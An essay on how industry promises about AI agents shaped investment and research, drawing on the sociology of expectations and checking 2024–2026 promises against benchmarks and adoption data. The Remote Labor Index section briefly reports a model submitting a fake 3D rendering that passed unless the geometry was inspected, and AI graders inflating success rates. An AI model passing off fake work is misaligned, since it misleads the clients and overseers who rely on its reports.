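# How industry promises about AI agents shape investment, research and safety

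## How promises about a technology can change what happens

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction between steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. A chatbot replies to a message, and the person who reads the reply decides what to do next. In an agent, other software treats the model's output as an instruction, such as to search the web, open a file or run code. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction, until the task ends or someone stops it. An agent asked for a cheap flight to Lisbon can compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket, whereas a chatbot will list some airlines.

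The line between chatbots and agents is blurry, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. But the number of steps matters a lot because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their actual success rates are higher. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a product that mostly fails into one that mostly works, and an outsider who sees one good demonstration can't tell which one the company has.

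Since 2024, AI companies have promised that agents will do much of the work people now do at computers, and outsiders have often had to decide how to respond before they could check these promises. People faced the same problem long before AI. Since the early 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied how promises about future technologies, including filtration membranes, hydrogen cars and nanotechnology, affect what people do in the present.

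Here, a promise is a public statement about what a technology will do, made by an interested party to win support. It may concern what agents will be able to do (a capability promise), how widely people will use them (an adoption promise) or how much money they will earn (a revenue promise), and a company can keep one of these while breaking another. An expectation is a belief about the future, which anyone can hold, whether or not they have a stake in it. Hype is intense collective attention to a technology, with claims that run ahead of the evidence. Such claims can still turn out to be true. People who said in 1999 that shoppers would one day buy their groceries and furniture online were ahead of the evidence but turned out to be right, although many of them lost money.

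### From promise to requirement

The standard account of how a promise gets its grip on people comes from Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis whose central claim is that promises turn into requirements. The process, which later writers call the promise–requirement cycle, runs roughly like this:

1. Someone makes a broad promise about a technology, and it attracts interest.
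2. The funders, users and regulators who take an interest translate the promise into something specific: a performance figure, a price, a date. Money and staff arrive on those terms, and for a while the developers can work without having to earn their keep.
3. The dates come round, and the supporters compare the results with the targets.
4. The developers strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it. The supporters add resources or take them away, and the cycle starts again with new targets.

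Once a laboratory accepts money to meet a promised target, the promise becomes an obligation, and other people plan around it. Supporters may tolerate a gap between promise and performance for some time, but someone eventually has to explain it.

Rivals feel the pressure too. When van Lente went to conferences on membrane technology (the fine filtration of liquids and gases), he found engineers asking what Shell was planning, what Japan's research programmes were doing and how far the Californian companies had got. Most started from the belief that membranes were coming and that others were already working on them, rather than from a problem that needed a membrane. Firms then treated each other's work as proof. One interviewee told him that the technology must be worth taking seriously because someone from a university was now writing its history.

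Van Lente returned to the subject in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, which treats hype as a resource that can give developers legitimacy, direction and coordination. A manager can more easily justify a project in a fashionable field, and sceptics have to explain their doubts more. Researchers who can't know which of ten approaches will work can see which one is most discussed. A chip maker, a software firm and a customer who all expect the same product in three years can each prepare their part without signing a contract. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes much the same effects and adds a stronger form of legitimacy, in which the new technology comes to seem necessary. People then tend to stop discussing whether to have it and discuss only when.

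*Technological hype and disappointment* (Bakker and Budde, 2012) distinguishes enactors, who develop and promote a technology, from selectors, who decide whether to fund, buy or endorse it. Enactors have reason to talk a technology up, while selectors have reason to be careful, and how careful they are largely determines whether hype spreads or dies. A company can be both, as when a cloud company sells its own agents and also owns shares in another developer. The paper studies the enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells, which set off both a race to innovate and a rhetorical race to raise expectations. The disappointment that followed did the most damage where nobody had turned the high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments, which could keep the work going after enthusiasm faded. This finding is relevant to the AI industry, which signs contracts for computing capacity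 years ahead.

### Predictions that act on what they predict

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour of failure could ruin a sound bank. Depositors hear the rumour and try to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay all its depositors at once, so the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

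Scholars now more often speak of performativity, a term with a different origin. As MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity*, the philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" in a 1956 radio talk for utterances that do something instead of reporting it. When a bride says "I do," for example, she is getting married. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, where a model can alter the market it supposedly only describes. Donald MacKenzie then worked it out in detail for finance in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006).

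MacKenzie sorts the cases by how much difference using a theory makes. Performativity is generic when people in a market use a piece of economics at all, as when a stockbroker quotes a share's "beta", a textbook measure of how strongly the share moves with the market, even if the client ignores it. Performativity is effective when using the economics makes a difference, as it did with index funds. Buying and holding every share in an index seemed like giving up until economists argued that professional stock-pickers could not reliably beat the market, after which index funds became an industry.

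MacKenzie calls the demanding kind Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. In this kind, using the theory makes the world more like the theory. His best example is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In the 1970s, traders in Chicago carried printed sheets of prices calculated from the formula. They bought options that looked cheap compared with the sheets and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices towards the formula's.

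People's use of a model can also undermine the model's own assumptions. MacKenzie and Bamford call this counter-performativity, and they don't apply the term to models that merely turn out wrong. The usual example is portfolio insurance, a method based on option theory for selling as prices fell. It assumed that the seller's own trades would hardly move the market. By October 1987, so many funds were using it that their selling probably deepened the crash.

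A performative expectation makes the outcome it describes more or less likely because people act on it. A study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, found an effect similar to the portfolio-insurance case. Vague, open-ended promises were powerful in policy debate but could make their own fulfilment harder. Firms held back from concrete investment because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want, so they waited for others to go first.

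*The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review of thousands of works that use the term "performativity", stresses that declaring something is never enough to make it happen. The statement must be credible, its proponents must have standing, and the people and equipment involved must be ready to respond. The same promise about AI agents will attract more investment if it comes from a company that has just shipped a popular product than if it comes from an unknown one.

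The concept has many critics, and some of their complaints are fair. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, a review of MacKenzie's book, points out that markets consist of what people do, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every market, and a concept that is true of everything explains little. MacKenzie himself rejects as crude the opposite extreme, that any formula would have made itself true if important enough people had backed it. Traders who priced options by a silly formula would soon have lost their money to traders who didn't. The interesting cases lie between these extremes. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), a summary by members of the same review team, who are sympathetic to the concept, acknowledges that the term risked becoming a vague slogan. The philosophy preprint *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* defines the generic kind so broadly that it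 includes any assertion with downstream effects.

*Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), a sceptical blog post, objects that theories change reality only to the extent that they help explain it, and that "counterperformativity" is a suspiciously convenient label for failed predictions. The first objection seems right, and a good account of promises has to allow for it. The second would be fair if scholars applied the label to every failed prediction, but MacKenzie and Bamford's narrower definition rules that out.

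The philosopher Uskali Mäki raises a subtler objection in *Performativity*, arguing that using the word broadly blurs the difference between constitutive and causal relations. Saying "I do" at the altar is part of marrying, whereas publishing a price formula affects prices only if traders use it. Nearly all promises about technology are of the causal kind. An executive who announces that agents will do the work of accountants doesn't get any of that work done by announcing it. Anyone who says the announcement changed something has to explain who did what because of it.

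### A small model with two outcomes

A few lines of arithmetic show when a promise can make itself true. Suppose that a project's chance of success depends on how many investors back it:

p = 0.1 + 0.8x

Here p is the chance of success and x is the share of investors who fund the project, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Each investor funds the project only if he expects p to be above 0.5.

If every investor expects the others to stay out, each assumes x = 0 and p = 0.1, which is far too low, so they all stay out, as expected. If every investor expects the others to come in, each assumes x = 1 and p = 0.9 and funds the project, so that expectation also proves correct. The tipping point is x = 0.5, and investors end up on whichever side of it they expect, even though the technology is the same in both cases. Merton's bank has the same structure, since depositors get the calm or the run that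 they expect.

In such a world, a promise can decide the outcome without persuading anyone about the technology. It only has to persuade investors that more than half of the others will invest. An investor who privately thinks the announcement is silly should still fund the project if he thinks the others believe it.

Change one number and this power goes:

p = 0.1 + 0.2x

Even with full funding, the probability of success, p, reaches only 0.3, so an investor who knows this formula will stay out whatever he expects the others to do. If a promoter convinces all the investors that the first formula holds when the second does, they all fund the project, and it fails seven times in ten. Their belief triples the project's chance of success, from 0.1 to 0.3, but that is still too low to justify the promise.

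Writers on hype less often mention the opposite case, in which a project is worth funding even if nobody else joins, as with p = 0.6 + 0.3x. Investors who understand such a project will fund it without any promises, so a promoter who later takes credit for their investment doesn't deserve it.

| Chance of success | If nobody funds | If everybody funds | What informed investors do |
|---|---|---|---|
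| p = 0.1 + 0.8x | 0.1 | 0.9 | All stay out or all come in, depending on what they expect of each other |
| p = 0.1 + 0.2x | 0.1 | 0.3 | All stay out |
| p = 0.6 + 0.3x | 0.6 | 0.9 | All come in |

The number in front of x measures how strongly the technology responds to effort. If a promise raises the share of funders by some amount, it raises the chance of success by that amount times this number. When the number is close to zero, belief moves money around but barely changes the chance of success. This allows for the sceptics' point that a theory, or a promise, can't create just any reality.

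Nobody knows beforehand how much funding will improve a project's chances, and an unfunded failure doesn't reveal it. Without funding, the steep project and the flat one each succeed one time in ten, so their failures look identical from the outside. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a promised technology disappoints, its promoters blame a shortage of resources (too little money, too much legislation, a society that wasn't ready) and seldom lose credibility. In the model, this excuse lasts because it is sometimes true and nobody can refute it while funding stays low. With full funding, the steep project fails one time in ten and the flat one seven times in ten, so the excuse starts to become less plausible.

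The model simplifies real cases. Investors differ in what they know and how much risk they can tolerate. Money takes years to have an effect, and money for one project is often taken from another. But the model shows that calling a promise self-fulfilling involves two separate claims, one about what people believed and one about how investment affected the technology.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations about a technology change over time is a curve that Jackie Fenn of the research and advisory firm Gartner drew in 1995. Expectations climb after a new technology appears (the "innovation trigger") and reach a "peak of inflated expectations". They then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off on a "plateau of productivity". The names draw partly on John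 Bunyan's allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Gartner's analysts applied the curve to their own fields, and it became better known after one of them used it in 1999 to predict the dot-com crash. Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) explains it in detail. Gartner has since placed AI agents on the curve, along with hundreds of other technologies.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence that technologies follow the curve, using Gartner's own technology databases, which should have favoured it. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and concluded that researchers might do better to look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of a technology's life, perhaps without keeping the hype cycle itself. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the yearly charts from 2000 onwards and was more critical. He found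 that few technologies travelled along the whole curve and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones in their early years.

Peaks and disappointments do occur, but the curve is a weak forecast. The recovery is probably its most doubtful part. Technologies often sink into the trough and stay there, and a reader who trusts the curve will take that disappointment as a sign that the plateau is coming.

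Yet managers still use the chart, and they may act on it. For *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) interviewed Fenn, who regards the chart as a mirror of reality. Pollock and Williams disagree with her. A manager who reads that a technology has entered the trough may put off buying it, and if enough managers do so, the trough gets deeper. They also report that Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, considers the curve a "folk theory", plainly wrong as a description but a plausible story that everybody in the business knows and can use. In MacKenzie's terms, the chart's performativity is at least generic and very likely effective. If it were Barnesian, meaning that technologies had come to follow the curve more closely because people use it, the curve's fit should have improved over time, and the reviews show no sign of this.

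### Waste or necessity

Scholars who agree that hype has effects still disagree about whether to put up with it.

Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* that hype not only exaggerates but also helps to settle which futures people consider possible and fundable, often at the expense of the alternatives. Two founders of that group spoke to the editor of Tech Policy Press in Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves said that the power to create hype is very unequal, and that talk of an inevitable future leads governments to think they must adapt to the technology industry. Jascha Bareis added that critics who attack a sensational claim also give it more attention. The journalist Marché Arends, who had spent a year investigating companies that recruit African workers to train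 language models, went further and described hype as a tool that powerful people use to exercise control. She wants to know whom to hold responsible for the harm.

On the other side, Pollock and Williams argue that radical innovation needs belief before evidence, because at first the evidence cannot exist. There has been no time to collect it, users and developers are still learning what the technology is for, and some products, such as telephones, are worth little until many people have them. Pollock and Williams borrow an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought that people begin ambitious projects partly because they underestimate the difficulties, and then, once committed, find the ingenuity to overcome them. The idea is attractive but easy to over-apply, because the stories that survive are about people who overcame the difficulties.

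Pollock and Williams ask researchers to study hype without deciding in advance whether it is true or false. They think hype becomes less likely to fulfil itself as a technology approaches the market. Early on, a grand claim can help create a field. Later, customers can see the product, industry analysts rank it against its rivals, and the company has to keep revising its claims to match.

Public debate can also correct hype. Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi, whose study the University of St Andrews summarised in *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026), analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after the launch of ChatGPT. They found that public argument worked as a form of collective learning that weeded out the wildest predictions while people stayed interested. They attribute this to the fact that anyone could try ChatGPT at once, so the finding may not apply to an agent that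 is supposed to run a company's purchasing for a quarter. Few people can test such an agent, testing takes months, and those who do it often have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the results.

Part of this disagreement is about how much enthusiasm for a technology changes what it achieves. Belsunces Gonçalves told Hendrix that AI cannot deliver the profits that would repay the investment in it. If he is right, enthusiasm won't change that outcome and is wasted; if he is wrong, it may have been what got the work funded. He gave no figures in the interview that would settle this, and general studies of hype can't settle it either, because the question has to be answered separately for each technology. Even if enthusiasm makes a large difference for AI, some of the critics' objections remain. Money and talent that go into one promised future are taken from others, and the people who bear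 the losses from a failure are often not the people who made the promise.

### What would show that a promise had an effect

To credit a promise with an effect, one must show that resources went to the technology before the promised capability existed, or that more went to it than the capability explains. These resources include money, researchers' time, regulators' attention and space on the public agenda.

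The first kind of evidence comes mostly from dates, and it is easiest to find early in a technology's development. *Biomass boom or bubble*, a long-run study of a method for turning plant matter into gas, notes that expectations tend to drive early research and development precisely because the technology still performs poorly and costs too much. If a company raises a billion dollars in March for a product that first works in November, the product's performance did not attract the money, and a promise is a likely explanation.

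Once a product partly works, dates no longer help much in separating the effect of promises from that of capability, and one has to compare amounts. Suppose that customers who went by measured performance would pay $10 million a year for an agent, and that investors value its maker as if customers would pay $100 million. Capability accounts for the first $10 million. Promises may account for some of the other $90 million, but there are other possible causes. The investors may have extrapolated from several years of steady improvement, in which case they would have paid the same had the company said nothing. They may have seen a better version in private. They may also be afraid of a rival, or have cheap money to invest. And sometimes the investment leads to the promises, when a company that has already raised a great deal makes larger promises to justify the sum.

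The most convincing evidence comes from cases in which the promise changed but the capability did not, such as when share prices or hiring plans moved within days of an announcement with no new product behind it. Comparisons between technologies can also help, by showing differences in attention that performance alone can't explain. Pollock and Williams recall, for example, that in the 1980s industrial robots dominated public and policy debate, while programmable logic controllers, which run factory machinery, drew far less attention and arguably changed more.

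The test applies whether or not the promise came true. A promise that the company kept or broke may have moved a great deal of money, or none beyond what would have moved anyway. The test also covers only the movement of resources. Whether the extra resources then improved the technology depends on how it responds to effort, which has to be judged from different evidence, such as what well-funded and poorly funded teams achieved on the same problem.

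## What companies promised about agents, and what came of it

Between September 2024 and October 2025, executives at several technology companies made promises about agents that are now old enough to check. The promises below are among the most quoted, so they are probably bolder than average. Most lacked either a date or something to count, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

### The promises

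In September 2024 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, launched Agentforce, which companies use to build agents for sales and customer service. He said the plan was "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". By December 2025 Salesforce had closed about 18,500 Agentforce deals, and customers were paying for only about half of them. One deal can cover many agents, but reaching a billion would have required an average of more than 50,000 agents per deal. Almost a year later the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, wrote that Salesforce had struggled to get the product going.

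Early in 2025, Benioff also said that agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in his January 2026 essay *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the audience at the CES trade show in January 2025 that "AI agents are the new digital workforce." According to Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*, Huang expected them to create a multitrillion-dollar industry. Neither man gave a year for this revenue, so nobody can show that the promises have failed.

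The best-known promise came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In a blog post that month he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025), that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The promise covers both capability and adoption, and it has a date. But "may" stops short of a commitment, and "first" sets a low bar, since a single agent at a single company might meet it. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* replaced "may" with "will" when it opened by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce.

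Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more concrete prediction that anyone could test. He said that 2025 would be the year of "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released agents that could use websites that year, but Newport describes one, ChatGPT Agent, spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property site.

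In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. It had not come true for programmers in general. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the promise was early and applied to a narrower group of people than his listeners probably assumed.

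The promise most clearly kept was OpenAI's promise of an automated research intern. Altman said on a livestream in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three weeks later, Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

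Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged its own success. That is a fair complaint about the procedure, but the definition is reasonable, because human interns also do roughly that kind of work, well-defined tasks under supervision. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information in July that he would take the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. It is less clear how much direction "under human direction" covers. OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also used the occasion to say that it was making strong progress towards the researcher due in 2028, which drew more attention to that target.

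| Promise | Kind | Due | Outcome at that date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benioff: a billion Agentforce agents | Adoption | End of 2025 | Missed by a very wide margin | Uptake still weak |
| Benioff and Huang: digital labour worth trillions | Revenue | No date | None possible | Still open |
| Altman: agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | Capability and adoption | 2025 | True in programming, hardly elsewhere | Agents far more capable, use still narrow |
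| Weil: ChatGPT runs errands | Capability | 2025 | Products on sale, often unreliable | Consumer agents have millions of users, some of whom watch them closely |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Capability and adoption | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, not in general | AI writes most code at leading AI companies |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | Capability and adoption | March 2026 | Not true in general | Not true in general |
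| Altman: a research intern | Capability | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition | OpenAI now aims for a researcher by March 2028 |

### What agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an agent could take over paid work. It uses 240 finished projects obtained from freelancers, mostly through the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

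An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional, with no partial credit. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which is reassuring for a judgment that involves taste.

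In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from a previous published record of 4.17%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times the October 2025 rate, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

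Better models account for only part of that. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the July round also added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back until the work passed or the budget ran out. The budget limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Buyers needn't care whether an improvement comes from the model or the software around it, but they do care about the bill, and on many of the smaller projects a $150 agent would have cost as much as the freelancer.

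In the same round, the Center tried to replace its human evaluators with AI, but the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. On one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which only someone who opened the 3D model and inspected its geometry would have noticed.

Mazeika and colleagues also left a lot of work out of the index, including projects that required physical labour or contact with other people, and those whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's place in search results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the remaining tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents can do whole jobs. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, which is often harder than producing it. But the index also excludes back-end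 programming, which is close to what agents do best.

The other much-quoted measure is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

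p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In a January 2025 podcast interview that Dyos quotes, Altman treated three hours of programming as an unambitious job for a future agent. He looked forward to agents doing what would normally "require like a whole organization over many years". The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and agents have since passed three hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

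A 27-hour horizon is less useful to an employer than it sounds, because few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. If b is 1, which is roughly in line with METR's earlier results, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under seven hours and a 99% chance on tasks of about sixteen minutes. METR can't confirm the last figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace.

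The growth rate of METR's time horizons is also more trustworthy than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

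Agents do worse on tasks without checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In June 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a test made from 1,490 real assignments in 55 industries. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the best system completed 26.2% of them and 8.6% of the hardest. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but when the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2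 Astra at real work?* (2026).

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that forecasters have misread METR's chart. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons people extrapolate from it are 33 times longer than those OpenAI records in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's. He is criticizing the extrapolation, which can fail even if METR's measurements are correct. The Remote Labor Index gives him some support. In programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for agents, but 凤凰网 reports that this pattern did not hold across the index's more varied projects. If so, a long horizon in software is weak evidence of how long an agent could work in another job, for example as an architect.

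### How much people use them

Use of AI has grown more slowly than its abilities. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, based on Census Bureau survey figures. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These surveys count chatbots as well as agents, so the figures for agents alone must be lower.

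The Census figure is also relevant to Amodei's promise. If as many as two in five firms in computing and publishing don't use AI, then AI can't be writing essentially all the code everywhere. But the survey counts firms, and a few large ones write much of the code, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.

The returns are also uneven. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Gartner, which also expects companies to cancel many of their agent projects, found that fewer than 10% of business deployments of agents were producing a "robust" return on investment, according to Olson. Low returns are normal early on, when companies are still paying to install a new technology, but Benioff, Huang and Altman promised faster results than that.

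Consumers have been slower still to adopt agents. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Agents ordered about 500 of the food deliveries and four of the rides, or fewer than two in a million of the total, according to figures from the chief financial officer's remarks on an earnings call, quoted by Olson. Meta's consumer agent, Muse, has done much better. About six weeks after its launch, it had 10 million users in the United States and Canada, more than a quarter of whom use it daily. But it can't access services from Apple, Amazon or several large banks, and Olson found that some users were supervising it, checking that it had read a bill properly or put the right things in the basket.

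### Why programming is different

A little arithmetic shows why people might leave a capable agent unused. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, the agent gets it right with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the whole thing. The expected human time is then

c + (1 − p)H

and using the agent saves time only if c is less than pH.

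If p is one half, handing over a 27-hour programming task saves time as long as explaining and checking take less than 13.5 hours. Programmers can usually manage that, because they can run automatic tests on the new code in minutes. For a three-minute takeaway order, the user has only 2.7 minutes to describe the meal and check the basket, even if the agent is right nine times in ten. A legal memo falls between the two, and a careful reviewer may need nearly as long to check one as to write it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Missed errors, like the fake rendering, make handing over work less attractive.

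Because code is easy to check, it is also easier to train models to program. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can grade the attempts. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction.

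The promises have come closest to coming true inside the companies that made them. OpenAI reports that the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent usage, made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments each, but it had more computing power than before. Little of the agents' output still went to high-level planning.

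METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because METR had unusual access and doesn't sell models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers can't retrace much of the reasoning behind the conclusion. Even a 1.3-fold increase would mean that agents had materially changed the output of at least one company, about a year after Altman's date.

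### The verdict on 2025

In January 2026, just after Altman's deadline had passed, Newport reviewed the promises and concluded that "none of that ended up happening". He thought agents had become impressive at programming, but said that nothing equivalent had arrived for other kinds of work. He wrote that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the industry had promised. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told him that the technology could never deliver them.

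This was about right for 2025. At the start of October, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was failing more than 97% of freelance projects. But it soon became outdated in 2026. A researcher who later joined METR made forecasts about AI on 14 January 2026. The next month, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". By November, the best agent on the index was failing less than 59% of projects, most of which were outside software. Marcus's "never" now looks hard to defend, at least for self-contained work.

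Newport's view has proved more accurate on adoption. Agents still haven't joined most workforces in the sense Altman seems to have meant, where a manager assigns a project to an agent as if to an employee. Newport also recommended that people respond to what the technology can do now rather than to predictions. That is sensible protection against hype, but plans made this way go out of date quickly when the technology improves this fast. A design studio that followed the advice in January would have planned around agents that could do almost none of its work, and would have needed a new plan by the autumn.

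### How people repair a missed promise

According to van Lente, developers who miss a target can strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it. Developers of AI agents have mostly qualified their promises, often with help from outsiders.

The simplest way to repair a missed prediction is to move its date. In the autumn of 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, said on a podcast that there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry". He thought "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name than the year of the agent. Karpathy meant this as a correction and had no deadline of his own to protect. But the phrase is also convenient for anyone who did, because it keeps the same goal, allows ten times as long to reach it, and can't be called wrong before about 2035.

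Another way to defend a prediction about agents is to define "agent" loosely. Within two weeks of Altman's post, OpenAI had added a feature called Tasks to ChatGPT, which set reminders and summarised the news. Dyos described it as the company's first version of an agent. By that definition agents had arrived almost at once, though few managers would have considered Tasks a colleague. The meaning of "intern" was also open to interpretation until OpenAI defined it, and a stricter reader could have insisted on an intern who needed help less often.

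Companies can also narrow their promises to the tasks agents do well. Gartner has found that agents do best on very specific jobs, such as matching invoices with purchase orders or answering questions about payroll. Olson asks whether cheaper, ordinary software could do those jobs instead. Narrowing the promise makes the claims about capability more credible but the claims about revenue less so, because a company can charge some fraction of a salary for an agent that replaces an accountant, while an agent that matches invoices has to compete with a software licence.

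Altman made a franker concession in May 2026, when he said he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then (TechRadar, *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*). He maintained that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and blamed the error on his intuitions about work. He had let an AI answer some of his messages, labelled as coming from "Sam's AI", and found that he didn't want to give up dealing with people himself. His experience is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, because a chief executive's messages aren't typical office work. Withdrawing a prediction of harm is also easier than withdrawing a sales forecast. Still, if agents had changed companies' output in 2025 as much as he had suggested they might, more of those jobs would probably have disappeared.

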